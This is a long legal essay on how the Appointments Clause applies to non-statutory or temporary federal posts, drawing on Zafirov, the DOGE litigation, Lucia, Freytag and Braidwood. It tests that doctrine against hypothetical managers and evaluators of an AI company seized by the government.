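In 2019 Clarissa Zafirov, a doctor, accused her employer and related companies of sending false diagnosis codes to Medicare to collect more money. The government left the case to her. In 2024 the defendants argued that she was an officer whom nobody had properly appointed, and that September Judge Kathryn Kimball Mizelle of the Middle District of Florida agreed and dismissed the suit. She reasoned that the False Claims Act had created an "office of relator", the relator being the private person who sues on the government's behalf. Because this office existed whether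 or not anyone occupied it, it did not matter that each relator brought only one case. She applied the same reasoning to another suit in May 2025, but according to Mayer Brown (2026), every other federal court that considered the question declined to follow her.

OLC had taken the opposite view in 2007. It acknowledged that Congress had in effect let relators appoint themselves as civil prosecutors, but it considered the role temporary and personal, with duties that were probably occasional and confined to a single case.

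On September 1, 2026, the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Florida, unanimously threw out Mizelle's ruling. Writing for the court, Branch held that relators do not occupy a continuing position. A relator receives one payment, and only if the case succeeds. Nobody can replace a relator who gives up, and when one dies, the estate continues the claim on the relator's behalf. No law mentions an "office of relator," and Branch knew of no precedent for treating a post as continuing merely because somebody might fill it.

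The defendants had pointed out that some of these cases last for years. This did not persuade Branch, because the pension surgeon could also have served for a year or more. Arnold & Porter's *A Continuing Question* (2026) explains that the court considered how long the role lasted together with the impermanence of its functions, so a long case could not make up for the lack of a permanent job.

Branch also declined to adopt the three factors from *Donziger* and returned to tenure, duration, emolument and duties. Both courts give great weight to whether a successor can take over. They differ on pay and on elapsed time, which the New York court counted in favor of officer status and Branch largely discounted. Branch called a continuing emolument a "critical characteristic" of an officer, whereas OLC regards pay as useful evidence but not essential, since most federal officers in the 1790s lived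 on fees from the public. An AI executive's status might therefore depend partly on where the lawsuit was filed.

The ruling left open two questions that bear on a seized company. Branch assumed, without deciding, that the usual test for officers applies to people who are not government employees, and she did not consider whether relators have significant authority. The case has gone back to Mizelle, who must consider whether relators are outside the President's supervision or exercise power that belongs to the President alone. Akerman's *Control Was the Question, Continuity Was the Answer* says a second appeal could bring all these issues to the full Eleventh Circuit or the Supreme Court, where several justices have shown interest. Dinsmore's *In Zafirov, 11th Circuit Upholds FCA Qui Tam Provisions Under Appointments Clause* reports that other challenges to the act are before the federal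 appeals courts in Philadelphia and New Orleans.

### A chief executive appointed for 90 days

Suppose that on January 4, 2027, the President seizes an AI developer under an emergency statute. The seizure order makes "the chief executive of the company" its manager for the United States for 90 days, with power to decide which agencies and businesses may use its models. That term runs to April 3. The President extends it by 90 days on April 4, July 3 and October 1, so the order expires on December 29, after 360 days. To isolate the question of continuity, assume that the post is federal, that the statute provides for it and that the manager has significant authority.

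From the first day, the post is not personal to its holder. If the chief executive resigned on May 10, the next one would become manager with the same powers and take over the same work, as Morrison did from McKay. The company's board would then have chosen a federal manager, which is a serious problem if that manager is an officer.

The duties are harder to classify. Federal officers have not traditionally run AI companies, so the historical part of OLC's 2025 guidance helps the government, although a challenger could cite the bank receivers. The other part helps the challenger, because each extension starts the day after the previous term ends and keeps the same post with the same powers, forming an unbroken chain. The work would also be hard to call incidental if several agencies relied on the company's models every day.

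The biggest change during the year is that the post looks less temporary. In January it has an end date three months away, much like the Bering Sea commissioner's job. One extension in April is consistent with an emergency that took longer than expected. With the second extension, on July 3, the President has twice decided to continue the post, which will have lasted about nine months when that term ends. The order still does not identify a task whose completion would end the post. At that point the post probably looks continuing. The October extension strengthens the case but adds little new.

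A court could easily choose an earlier date, because OLC would also consider how long a post is likely to last. Morrison did not have to serve for several years before she became an officer. On this view, the extensions are evidence of the kind of post the President created in January. If the original order allowed renewal for as long as the emergency continued, and the manager was signing three-year contracts for computing power by February, a business that lost access to the models that month could argue that the 90-day limit was never realistic and that the manager had been an officer all along.

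A judge who followed Branch would give less weight to the 360 days, but would still see large differences between this manager and a relator. The manager runs a whole company instead of pursuing one case, and has a successor. The case for officer status would be weakest on pay, because if the company kept paying the chief executive's salary and Congress appropriated nothing for the post, there might be no federal emolument.

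If one line of the order were changed so that it appointed Ruth Alder, the current chief executive, by name and lapsed if she left, the likely answer on July 3 would change from continuing to not continuing. If she resigned on May 10, the next chief executive would get no federal powers and the government would have no manager at the company. Her role would be closer to a relator's, because nobody could take it over. Even after the second extension, the government would have a good argument that the post was hers alone, though a less secure one than in a relator's case, because she would still be running the entire company.

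Naming her matters only because of what happens when she leaves. If she resigned and the President responded with a new order on May 11 giving the same powers to somebody else, the duties would continue, and the post would look much as it did under the original wording. To keep the benefit of naming her, the government would have to let the post end when she left, which is hard to imagine at a company it had thought important enough to seize.

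### An expert hired for one evaluation

A department might hire a security researcher for six weeks, at a fixed fee, to find out whether the seized company's newest model can break into well-defended computer networks. Her duties would end when she delivered her report, and nobody would succeed her. She would be in almost the same position as the merchant in *Auffmordt*, who was also chosen for special knowledge to deal with one case, and would probably not be an officer. That might be so even if the contract made her finding binding on the company, since the merchant's valuation could be final too.

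A 2016 D.C. Circuit decision makes a binding finding riskier. The court held that an arbitrator was an officer, even though the post would be filled only if Amtrak and the Federal Railroad Administration had a particular kind of dispute, and the arbitrator's only duty was to resolve it. In *Donziger*, the Second Circuit cited that decision to support the idea that a temporary post can be an office. An expert who makes the final decision on whether a model may be released might also be an officer. The department could avoid the argument by having the expert advise and a properly appointed official decide.

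Hiring the researcher again for the next model would not change much if each contract were separate, because the pension surgeon could perform fifty examinations in a year without becoming an officer. Putting her on a list of experts the department might call would not matter either. In 1900 the Attorney General concluded that people on a six-year list of international arbitrators did not hold offices, partly because they might never hear a dispute. The answer would be different if the department created a post of chief evaluator, paid its holder a salary between evaluations and sent that person every new model. The chief evaluator would have general functions and a standing right to act, and would hold a continuing position even in a year when the company released nothing.

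## Posts created by executive order instead of statute

The chief executive in the 90-day example ran the seized company under a statute that provided for the post. A President who seized an AI developer in a hurry might instead act by executive order, without such a statute, as Truman did when he seized the steel mills. No act of Congress described the role of the mills' managers.

The government could argue that the manager is outside the Appointments Clause because officers hold posts established by law, and no law established this one. A business that lost access to the developer's models on the manager's orders could reply that only Congress may create a federal office, so the President had no right to set up the post. According to the Congressional Research Service, the Supreme Court has not squarely decided whether the lack of a statute defeats an Appointments Clause claim, or whether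 someone in such a post violates the separation of powers by exercising significant authority.

### What "established by Law" requires

The Appointments Clause covers officers whose appointments the Constitution does not otherwise provide for, "and which shall be established by Law." On the usual reading, Congress creates the offices and the President fills them. In *Congressional Power over Office Creation*, West argues from text, structure and history that only Congress can create offices.

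The Clause also requires Congress to act "by Law" before inferior officers can be appointed without Senate confirmation. A manager whom the Senate has not confirmed may therefore need a statute both to create the post and to allow the appointment.

A statute that sets out a post's duties, pay and method of appointment easily meets the first requirement. Many federal posts have no such statute. A department may create a post by regulation under a statute that gives it general power but never names the post. The Office of Legal Counsel accepted this in 2007, when it wrote that an office will ordinarily exist "by or under authority of a statute." One of its examples was the agent of fortifications in the 1823 case *Maurice*, whose post came from Army regulations that Congress had approved.

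The lower courts are split, according to the Congressional Research Service. In 2024 a federal court in North Carolina considered the Agriculture Department's Judicial Officer, a post that Congress had not created but had explicitly let the Secretary of Agriculture create. The court considered that authority enough. A court in Alaska accepted a board based on a vaguer statute, which let department heads issue regulations "necessary and appropriate" to carry out certain duties. Appeals courts affirmed both decisions on other grounds, without settling the question.

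Other judges look for the post in a statute. In January 2025 a federal court in Virginia held that directors of the US Center for SafeSport, which handles abuse complaints in Olympic sports, did not hold posts established by law, because the statute on amateur sports "says nothing" about the center's board. The appeals court in Richmond heard argument in that case in December 2025. The federal appeals court in San Francisco reached a similar result in 2025 for immigration officials who issue certain removal orders, partly because no statute fixed their duties, pay or means of appointment. If these courts are right, the directors of a seized AI company could fall outside the Clause because Congress had not mentioned them in a statute.

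### Whether a missing statute helps the government

The government's best authority is the statement in *Lucia* that a person must occupy a continuing position "established by law to qualify as an officer." Read literally, this means that someone whose post was not created by statute would be an employee at most, however much power they had.

But everyone in *Lucia* agreed that the administrative judges held posts established by law, so the Court had no reason to consider people whose posts were not. The sentence may only have explained why those judges resembled others the Court had already treated as officers. In its 2025 guidance, the Office of Legal Counsel called the sentence a "passing statement" and referred readers to its own 2007 opinion.

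The D.C. Circuit doubted the literal reading before *Lucia*, in *Tucker v. Commissioner*. Larry Tucker offered a compromise on his federal tax debt, and employees of the tax agency's Office of Appeals rejected it. He argued that these employees were officers who had not been properly appointed. A 1998 act entitled taxpayers to a hearing in their office, but no statute had created their positions. Williams (2012) wrote for the court that it would seem "anomalous" if the Clause did not apply to such positions merely because neither Congress nor the executive branch had formally created them.

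Later courts have often quoted that remark, but the court that made it did not decide the question, because it found that the employees had too little authority to be officers anyway. Williams was also describing positions to which Congress had assigned significant authority without creating a formal post. The problem is different when a President seizes a company without a statute, because Congress has not assigned authority to anyone.

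The Office of Legal Counsel (OLC) uses the example of a contractor hired to supervise the Justice Department. This example has the same limit, because Congress authorizes the contract and delegates the power, and only the label "office" is missing. OLC concluded that the test is whether a post carries continuing federal authority "by law", whatever form the law takes, but it excluded posts created *ultra vires*, meaning beyond the creator's legal power. It did not say that the holder of such a post is free of the Appointments Clause, and it would be odd if an unlawful origin put someone in a better position than a lawful one.

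In a concurrence in *Trump v. United States* (2024), the presidential immunity case, Justice Clarence Thomas questioned whether any statute had established the post of the special counsel prosecuting Trump. The English king could both create and fill offices, and the Declaration of Independence complained of his "multitude of New Offices." Thomas argued that the framers let the President fill offices but required Congress to create them, so that a President "cannot create offices at his pleasure."

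On this view, the missing statute is itself the violation, so the government cannot use it as a defense. No other justice joined the concurrence, so it binds no court. Two weeks later, however, Judge Aileen Cannon in Florida dismissed the special counsel's other case against Trump, over classified documents, after finding that none of the statutes the government cited authorized the special counsel's appointment. The special counsel had claimed to act under statutes, which the manager in a seizure based only on a presidential order could not do.

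### The litigation over Elon Musk and DOGE

The closest recent test concerns Elon Musk's role in the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), which President Trump set up by executive order on January 20, 2025. As Judge Tanya Chutkan of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia described it in *State of New Mexico v. Musk* (2025), the order renamed the US Digital Service, a White House technology office dating from 2014, rather than creating a department. It cited no statute for the renamed body. Inside that body, the order created a temporary organization that was to end on July 4, 2026. For the temporary organization, Trump relied on a law that allows such organizations to carry out "a specific study or other project" for up to three years.

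Formally, DOGE's role was mostly advisory. It was to modernize government software, and later orders required agencies to consult it about hiring, contracts and regulations. The plaintiffs alleged that Musk in practice gave orders, and that he and his staff had cancelled contracts, stopped payments, put employees on leave and largely dismantled the US Agency for International Development (USAID), the foreign aid agency. Musk had not been confirmed by the Senate, and his formal status was "special government employee", which limited him to 130 days of service in a year.

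Fourteen states brought the first of the two Washington suits, and the government asked Chutkan to dismiss it. Its lawyers argued that whether the Clause applies depends only on a person's *de jure* authority, the power the law formally gives them, and not on their *de facto* authority, the power they actually use. On this argument Musk could not be an officer, because he held no office that Congress had created and had no formal power to cancel anything. The lawyers also said that he was only an adviser, and that Presidents have always had advisers.

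Chutkan rejected the argument as circular on May 27, 2025. If it were right, she wrote, the President could let a foreign leader direct American troops without violating the Appointments Clause, because no statute would have created that job either. She also thought the law on temporary organizations did much less than the government needed, because it allows a President to set up a body but gives the body no powers of its own. The government had compared DOGE to a temporary office for Iraq that President George W. Bush created in 2007. But Bush relied on both that law and another that gave the State Department power over foreign affairs, while the DOGE order relied on the temporary organizations law alone.

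The states later dropped out, leaving a similar suit by four nonprofit groups, including the Sierra Club. Chutkan ruled on that suit on March 23, 2026, in *State of New Mexico v. Musk* (U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia). She again refused to dismiss the Appointments Clause claim, reasoning that a President who invents an office and gives it unlawful powers invites "more—not less" scrutiny. Musk had left the government by then, but she held that the claim could continue against whoever succeeded him as DOGE's leader. A separate claim that DOGE had acted without any legal authority also survived.

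Two other claims failed, including a general separation-of-powers claim that Chutkan dismissed because it in substance alleged violations of statutes about spending and agencies. Opponents of an AI seizure would face the same obstacle if they relied only on arguing generally that the President had ignored Congress. Chutkan also denied the groups' request for early access to evidence but let them file a narrower one.

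USAID workers brought a parallel case in Maryland. In March 2025, Judge Theodore Chuang found that they were likely to succeed on their Appointments Clause theory for at least one decision they attributed to Musk, and granted a preliminary injunction. The appeals court in Richmond suspended the injunction while the government appealed. On August 13, 2025, Chuang refused to dismiss the case, except for the claims against Trump himself. The Constitutional Accountability Center, a legal group that filed a brief against dismissal, says in its case summary, *J. Doe 4 v. Musk*, that the Clause has two separate requirements. Congress must create the office, and then somebody must fill it by a permitted method. The group argued that Trump had violated the first requirement by creating Musk's role, regardless of whether Musk was properly chosen.

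On February 4, 2026, Chuang allowed the plaintiffs in the Maryland case to question Musk and two former USAID officials under oath. He had earlier told the government to produce documents showing who ordered the main steps in closing the agency, and it had produced none. He took this to mean that the orders were given orally, according to the Yale Journal on Regulation's *Deposing the Sorcerer’s Apprentice* (2026).

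Chutkan and Chuang both decided that the lack of a statute does not by itself defeat the plaintiffs' claim, which is the legal point that matters for a seizure. Both are trial judges, so other judges need not follow them, and an appeals court could still disagree. None of these rulings is a final decision that Musk was an officer. On a motion to dismiss, a judge assumes that the plaintiffs' factual claims are true and asks whether they would amount to a violation, so Musk may still turn out to have been an adviser whose suggestions properly appointed officials chose to adopt.

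### A pay overseer created by regulation

A department can create a powerful post without a new act of Congress if an existing statute gives it broad enough authority. The Treasury used such authority after the 2008 financial crisis to create an overseer for executive pay at bailed-out companies.

The bailout act of October 2008 told the Secretary of the Treasury to set pay standards for companies that took federal money. It did not mention an overseer, but it let the Secretary hire employees, issue regulations and take whatever actions he thought necessary to carry out the act. In June 2009 the Secretary used those powers to issue a rule establishing the Office of the Special Master. The rule let him appoint the office's head and dismiss that person without notice or cause, and he appointed Kenneth Feinberg.

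The Special Master had real power over private businesses. He decided whether to approve the pay of certain highly paid staff at the companies with the largest bailouts. A company had 30 days to ask him to reconsider, and his final decision was binding. He could also review earlier bonuses at any company in the program and negotiate repayment if he found them contrary to the public interest.

The program's inspector general asked whether the Special Master was independent enough to be a principal officer. The Office of Legal Counsel's *Special Master for Troubled Asset Relief Program Executive Compensation* (2010) concluded that he was not. The Treasury Secretary could fire him at will. The Treasury also read its own rule as letting the Secretary review the Special Master's decisions, and OLC found that reading reasonable even though the rule called the decisions "final and binding." The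 Special Master's duties were narrow, and his post would end when the companies had met their obligations under the bailout.

OLC accepted the assumption, shared by the Treasury and the inspector general, that the Special Master was an officer. It did not decide that question, so its opinion is not a ruling that a post created by regulation is established by law. The opinion is still good evidence of how the executive branch behaves, since nobody involved seems to have thought that the lack of a statutory post took Feinberg outside the Clause. A contributor to a discussion published by the Federalist Society (2010) also found it hard to argue that he was not an officer, and considered him "certainly" an inferior one.

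### A seizure under a statute that never mentions managers

A President who seized an AI company without a statute would probably lose in court before the manager's status was considered, as Truman did after seizing the steel mills. The harder case is an emergency statute that authorizes the takeover but does not provide for managers or directors. It might let the President take possession of any company whose technology is essential to national defense, operate it until the emergency ends, and issue the necessary regulations. Here again, the company is assumed to be part of the government, and the post is assumed to be continuing and to carry significant authority.

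The government's safest course would be to copy the Treasury. The President could assign the takeover to the Secretary of Commerce, who would issue a regulation creating the post of federal manager and keep the power to dismiss the manager and review the manager's decisions. The North Carolina and Alaska courts would probably accept the post as established by law because it rests on a power that Congress granted, though the judge in the SafeSport case might not. Congress could also hardly authorize the government to operate a company without expecting someone to manage it.

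The Clause's second reference to law, which allows Congress to let department heads appoint inferior officers, is a bigger difficulty. A power to operate a company does not clearly include a power to appoint officers, and if the statute does not let the Secretary appoint them, the default is Senate confirmation. The bailout act at least mentioned hiring. A judge as strict as Cannon could accept that the post was lawfully created and still find that the Secretary had no right to fill it.

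If the President instead made the manager answer directly to the White House, the manager would need Senate confirmation whatever the statute or regulation said, because someone whom only the President supervises is a principal officer, as Chutkan reasoned about DOGE's leader. Setting up a temporary organization for the seizure would not remove that requirement. On Chutkan's reading, such an organization would have no power over the company beyond what the emergency statute provided.

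The government might also avoid creating any post. The Secretary could write to the company's chief executive with instructions to carry on under federal direction. In a later lawsuit, the government would argue that the chief executive's job came from the company's bylaws and that no federal law had established it. This is a more respectable version of the *de jure* argument from the DOGE cases, because here Congress would have approved the takeover.

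The argument would still be weak if the chief executive made the final decisions. Congress would have authorized the government to operate the company, and the chief executive would use that power. The remark in *Tucker* applies much better here than to a seizure without a statute. OLC's contracting example also applies, since the government can't avoid the Appointments Clause by sending a chief executive a letter any more than it can by signing a contract.

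The government would have a stronger case if the Secretary really made the decisions. In *Andrade v. Regnery* (1987), the D.C. Circuit upheld a program of federal layoffs that an unappointed staff member had planned and largely carried out, because a properly appointed official had final authority over it. The Office of Legal Counsel similarly thought that a post that exists only to assist someone with legal authority is not an office. The chief executive could therefore prepare a decision to cut off a customer, and the Secretary could approve it before it took effect. But Chutkan refused to apply *Andrade* to DOGE because the plaintiffs alleged the reverse, that an unappointed person was giving orders to appointed officials. A Secretary who signed whatever the company sent, without understanding the models, would risk the same finding. The Maryland case suggests that the government should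 keep written records of who decided.

The manager's position is harder to defend legally if the manager claims power over other companies. Judge Chutkan declined to read the word "project" in the law on temporary organizations as permission to shut down agencies, because Congress does not usually grant sweeping powers in such vague terms. On the same reasoning, a court could hold that a power to operate one AI company includes managing its staff and computers but not inspecting rival laboratories. A manager who inspected them anyway could face both an Appointments Clause claim and a claim that no law authorized the inspections.

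The two defects also need different repairs. If the post exists but the wrong person made the appointment, the President can nominate the same manager for Senate confirmation. If no law established the post, Congress has to create it before the Senate can confirm anyone. Congress could do so in the emergency statute, with a sentence allowing the Secretary to appoint and supervise a manager for any company the government takes over.

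## What counts as significant authority

A manager whose post Congress created in the takeover statute would hold a continuing federal position established by law, as do many federal workers who are not officers. Officers differ from those workers in having "significant authority". The Supreme Court has not defined that phrase, and has decided one post at a time whether the holder's powers were enough.

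### The election commission

The phrase "significant authority" comes from *Buckley v. Valeo* (1976), a challenge to the Federal Election Commission, which Congress had set up to administer campaign finance laws. The President chose two of the six voting members, leaders of the House and Senate chose the other four, and both houses had to confirm all six. This method of appointment was plainly unconstitutional if the commissioners were officers.

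The Supreme Court sorted the commission's powers into three groups. One group concerned information, such as receiving reports, publishing them and investigating. The commissioners could keep these powers because Congress could have given the same work to one of its own committees.

The commission also filled in the statute's details by making rules and issuing advisory opinions. The opinions had legal effect, because anyone who followed one in good faith was legally presumed to have obeyed the law. To secure compliance, the commission decided which candidates qualified for public campaign money and could sue violators without involving the Attorney General. It could also bar a candidate who had failed to file a required report from running for federal office until a year after the end of the term the candidate had sought.

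The Court held that only officers could make the rules, issue the opinions, decide eligibility and bring the suits. It reasoned partly that earlier cases had treated a first-class postmaster and the clerk of a federal trial court as inferior officers, so commissioners with this much power surely ranked at least as high.

*Buckley* is a good guide for officials who resemble the commissioners, but less useful for anyone with more modest powers. Its comparison with a postmaster suggests that fairly ordinary officials can be officers. However, the Court called employees "lesser functionaries" subordinate to officers in a footnote, without indicating how much power they may have. The Court also accepted that non-officers may do work far enough removed from administering and enforcing public law, and much of an AI company's work could fit that description.

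### Judges without the last word

*Freytag v. Commissioner* (1991) arose from a tax shelter dispute over roughly $1.5 billion in taxes. According to the Federalist Society's summary, the taxpayers had agreed to let a special trial judge of the US Tax Court hear their case. After a 14-week trial, the special trial judge drafted an opinion against them, and a regular judge adopted it as the court's own. The taxpayers then argued that the special trial judge's appointment was invalid.

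Special trial judges could decide small cases. They could also preside over large ones, but their opinion had no effect unless a regular judge adopted it. The government therefore argued that they were mere employees in large cases. The Court replied that this ignored the importance of their work before the final decision. They took testimony, conducted trials, ruled on what evidence to admit and could enforce discovery orders, which require the parties to hand over information. Because they used "significant discretion" in this work, they were officers even when a regular judge made the final decision.

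The Court also relied on a second ground. The government had conceded that special trial judges were officers in small cases, and the Court thought it made no sense for the same person to be an officer in some cases and an employee in others. On that reasoning, one significant power can make the whole post an office, however routine the rest of the job. The taxpayers won this argument but still lost the case, because the Court upheld the way Congress had provided for the judges' appointment.

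In *Lucia et al. v. Securities and Exchange Commission* (2018), the Supreme Court applied *Freytag* to the administrative law judges of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). The SEC had accused Raymond Lucia of using misleading slideshows to market a retirement strategy to prospective clients. Cameron Elliot, one of the SEC's five administrative law judges, heard nine days of testimony and argument, imposed $300,000 in civil penalties, and barred Lucia from the investment industry for life. SEC staff, not the commissioners, had appointed Elliot, so his appointment was invalid if he was an officer.

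The question had divided the lower courts, and the ten appeals judges in Washington who reheard Lucia's case split evenly. The Justice Department first argued that the SEC's judges were employees, then changed sides. The Supreme Court appointed a private lawyer, Anton Metlitsky, to defend the ruling that the government no longer supported.

Metlitsky and the government each asked the Court to define significant authority. Metlitsky proposed the power to bind the government or private parties in one's own name rather than a superior's. The government proposed the power to bind people "on significant matters" or to perform other important functions distinctive to a sovereign. Justice Elena Kagan, writing for six justices, adopted neither definition because the SEC's judges were "near-carbon copies" of the Tax Court's, so *Freytag* was enough to decide the case. She acknowledged that the Court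 might one day need to refine the test.

Kagan compared the two groups of judges power by power. The main difference was that the Tax Court's judges could fine or jail people who defied them, while the SEC's could only take lesser steps, such as excluding them from the hearing or suspending a lawyer from the case. She considered those steps sufficient, but left open whether someone who presides over hearings must have all four powers in *Freytag* to be an officer.

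If the commission declined to review a decision by one of the SEC's judges, the decision became final and counted as the commission's own. In this respect the SEC's judges had more power than the special trial judges in large tax cases. Kagan thought this made Lucia's case stronger than *Freytag*, but she did not make it a requirement. She wrote in a footnote that *Freytag*'s main reasoning "explicitly rejects" the theory that every officer must have final authority. The Congressional Research Service infers that a power to make final decisions might now be enough for officer status, though it is not necessary. It is less sure about ministerial decisions, in which an official applies fixed criteria with little judgment.

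### A health panel whose advice became binding

*Kennedy v. Braidwood Management* (2025) involved a post whose powers grew after Congress created it, while most of the disputed posts in these cases had the same powers throughout.

The US Preventive Services Task Force recommends screenings and other ways to prevent disease. When Congress wrote it into statute in 1999, the Task Force only advised doctors. In 2010 the Affordable Care Act required private health plans and insurers to cover certain services the Task Force recommended, at no cost to patients. An employer that provided health insurance was among those who challenged the members' appointments.

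As the Congressional Research Service explains the decision, the panel's members were employees while they only gave advice, but they have exercised significant authority since 2010, when Congress made some of their recommendations binding on insurers. That change was enough to make them officers, even without a change in the kind of medical research they did. If Congress ordered AI developers to follow the recommendations of a federal laboratory's safety evaluators, the evaluators' status might change in the same way.

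The challengers called the members principal officers and the government called them inferior officers, so the Court did not have to decide whether they were officers at all. But the distinction between officers and employees was still part of its reasoning, because it needed to explain why the 1999 statute had lawfully let the director of a health agency, who was not the head of a department, choose the members. It explained that the members were then only employees.

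The members are officers even though the Secretary of Health and Human Services can dismiss them at will and block their recommendations before they take effect. The Court treated that supervision as a reason to call them inferior officers, so a superior's veto does not by itself make an officer an employee.

The Congressional Research Service noted in its May 2026 update that not every task connected with rulemaking, enforcement or hearings counts as significant authority. Someone who only investigates or gives advice before an agency makes a rule may have too little authority. It is unsettled whether awarding grants or signing contracts counts, and the Eleventh Circuit's 2026 whistleblower ruling did not address that question.

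### Four competing definitions

These cases settle the status of officials who closely resemble a judge, a regulator or a member of the health panel. For other posts, lawyers need a more general account of what makes authority significant, and they have proposed several.

In 2007 the Office of Legal Counsel (OLC) read "significant authority" as shorthand for the older idea that an officeholder has received part of the government's sovereign power. It defined this as power that the government lawfully confers to bind other people, or the government itself, for the public benefit. Arresting suspects, issuing regulations, granting licenses and commanding troops all qualify, but giving advice and looking after a building or its mail do not. OLC relied heavily on an 1822 opinion by Maine's highest court, which distinguished an officer, whose acts can bind other people, from an agent hired to protect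 timber on public land.

Under this definition, an officer doesn't need discretion. The first federal marshals, for example, were officers, although they mostly carried out specific court orders. An officer's decisions don't have to be final either. OLC cited early revenue officers, whose decisions classifying goods or property could be appealed twice, the second time to the Treasury Secretary. The definition therefore covers many people, including fairly junior ones, provided they can change someone's legal position.

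In January 2025, the Office of Legal Counsel gave a narrower account, under which officers differ from employees in the nature and relative importance of their functions. It found support in Chief Justice Marshall's 1823 opinion on the Army's agent of fortifications, who had "important duties", and in a 1908 Attorney General opinion that attributed greater "importance, dignity, and independence" to an officer's position.

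OLC said it was clarifying its approach, not changing it. It conceded only that the 2007 wording, read in isolation, might seem to play down the importance of an official's duties. The 2007 opinion went further than that, since it cited as support some of the old cases behind *Buckley* that treated "arguably insignificant positions" as offices. But OLC was probably right that the executive branch had never applied the broader definition to everyone it could cover.

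The 2025 account fits the Supreme Court's recent cases well because it lets the Court weigh a post's duties as a whole. Its drawback is that importance is a matter of degree, so two lawyers could agree on everything a manager does and still disagree about whether it is important enough.

Justices Clarence Thomas and Neil Gorsuch would not consider how important an official's duties are. In a concurrence in *Lucia*, Thomas argued that the founders probably regarded every federal civil official with a continuing statutory duty as an officer, however minor the duty. He relied on historical research by the legal scholar Jennifer Mascott, who had also filed a brief supporting Lucia.

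Mascott's evidence comes from founding-era usage and the practice of the earliest Congresses. An "officer" ordinarily meant anyone who performed a continuous public duty, and "of the United States" seems to have been another way of saying "federal". People used "officer" for record keepers, clerks and tidewaiters, who watched goods come ashore at a customhouse. According to Thomas's summary, the earliest Congresses required nearly all officials with ongoing statutory duties to be appointed in compliance with the Clause. He attributed the exceptions, which included deputies and military officers, to background principles of the law at the time.

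The Office of Legal Counsel (OLC) declined to adopt this view, largely because large numbers of federal workers might then need appointments from the President, a court or a department head. As early as 1879 the Supreme Court thought that the overwhelming majority of people working for the government were not officers, and it has since observed that the proportion who are employees has risen. OLC also objected that importance, which the modern cases treat as central, would no longer matter.

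The size of the workforce is not a conclusive objection, because a department head may be able to appoint thousands of officers by approving candidates whom subordinates have found and vetted. But Justice Stephen Breyer, writing separately in *Lucia*, worried that classifying officials as officers might remove their legal protection against dismissal, and that later rulings along these lines could undermine the merit-based civil service.

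Thomas's historical account has supporters outside the Court. Schiff and Dunford (2022), in *Distinguishing Between Inferior and Non-Inferior Officers Under the Appointments Clause*, agree that importance should not separate officers from employees, and think it should instead separate principal officers from inferior ones. Both are attorneys at the Pacific Legal Foundation, which filed a brief supporting Lucia. Their approach would make many more people officers but would require Senate confirmation only for those with the most important powers.

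Justice Sonia Sotomayor wanted a narrower test than the majority's. In a dissent that Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg joined, she argued that a person must be able to make final decisions that bind the government or others to have significant authority. Her main reason was that Congress and federal agencies could then rule out as an officer anyone who only investigates, advises or recommends, without a long inquiry into how important the advice is.

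She cited the same 1822 Maine opinion as OLC, and an 1899 report in which a House committee concluded that a commission with power only to investigate and report did not hold an office. OLC had used both in 2007 to distinguish binding acts from advice, but it had not required that a binding act be final.

Sotomayor would have held that the SEC's judges were employees. The commission could reconsider their decisions from scratch and take new evidence, and in recent years it had granted every request for review. Even when it declined to review a decision, the decision became final only after the commission issued an order, and by statute the judge's action then counted as the commission's. Kagan read this to mean that a judge could sometimes make the final decision, while Sotomayor thought only the commission ever did. To reconcile her view with *Freytag*, Sotomayor had to treat that case's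 main reasoning as unnecessary and rely on its second ground.

Because six justices rejected a finality requirement, a lower court could not adopt one today. *Braidwood* makes the requirement even harder to defend, because the Court regarded the panel's members as officers although it described them as lacking power to make a final decision for the United States. Finality can still help show that someone is an officer, but it is a poor guide on its own. As Schiff and Dunford point out, an official might make a final decision to buy a pencil. That example does not refute Sotomayor, who thought finality was necessary for significant authority but did not claim it was sufficient.

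The definitions give different results for posts that the Court has already considered. The answers for the health panel come from applying definitions that were all written before *Braidwood*, without that case in mind.

| Definition | SEC judge | Health panel before 2010 | Health panel since 2010 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power to bind | Officer | Employee | Officer |
| Importance of functions | Officer | Probably an employee | Officer |
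| Ongoing statutory duty | Officer | Probably an officer | Officer |
| Final, binding decisions | Employee | Employee | Doubtful |

The panel's early years are a particular problem for Thomas's definition. From 1999 its members had a continuing statutory job of making recommendations, and on his view it should not matter that doctors and insurers were free to ignore those recommendations. Yet the Court said in *Braidwood* that the members were mere employees during that period.

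Breyer suggested a different approach, which no other justice joined. He would have given substantial weight to whether Congress meant a post to be an office. A court would look for clues in the statute, including how much authority the post carries, whether its method of appointment matches one in the Clause, and whether it has protections against dismissal that an officer could not constitutionally have. This would give Congress considerable but limited freedom in designing a federal AI company. Breyer thought the election commissioners in *Buckley* had such extensive powers that Congress could not have exempted them from the Clause.

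### People who act for a superior

Thousands of people who are not officers bring lawsuits and make arrests for the government, even though *Buckley* treated the power to sue as significant authority. They can do this because the law usually gives the power to someone higher up, and they exercise it on that person's behalf.

The Office of Legal Counsel cites *Steele v. United States* (1925) for this principle. There the Supreme Court concluded that deputy US marshals were not officers, even though they could use force. The Attorney General had expressed the idea in 1871, when he discussed early statutes that did not require certain subordinates to be appointed as officers. He called them "representatives of the officers who appoint them" and suggested that Congress may have thought the office really belonged to the superior.

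OLC applies the same reasoning to ordinary federal agents and to line attorneys, the Justice Department lawyers who handle individual cases. A line attorney may question witnesses and argue before a judge, but does so to help a superior conduct the government's litigation, within limits set by the department's rules and supervisors. The commissioners in *Buckley*, by contrast, had primary responsibility for bringing certain civil suits and could do so without the Attorney General.

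This may also explain why the private prosecutors in Steven Donziger's contempt case were officers when most federal prosecutors are not. The judge gave them the case directly, so they were not acting for an officer who was in charge of it.

OLC limits this exception to subordinates who merely help or represent a superior with responsibilities received directly from a statute or regulation, and who have not directly received such responsibilities themselves. Supervision alone does not bring someone within it. The SEC's judges were officers even though they worked under the commission, which had delegated Lucia's hearing to Elliot and could have heard the case itself. One difference between these judges and subordinates within the exception is that the commission's regulations gave the judges powers to exercise in their own hearings, such as issuing subpoenas and ruling on evidence.

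For the same reason, putting a superior's name on the paperwork may not keep a subordinate an employee. If a department's regulations let that subordinate decide a class of cases, a court could conclude that the power belongs to the subordinate's post.

### A deputy marshal under each definition

A deputy marshal is a good test of the four definitions because the job combines serious power over individuals with low rank. If the post is permanent and a statute provides for it, the only question is whether the deputy's authority is significant.

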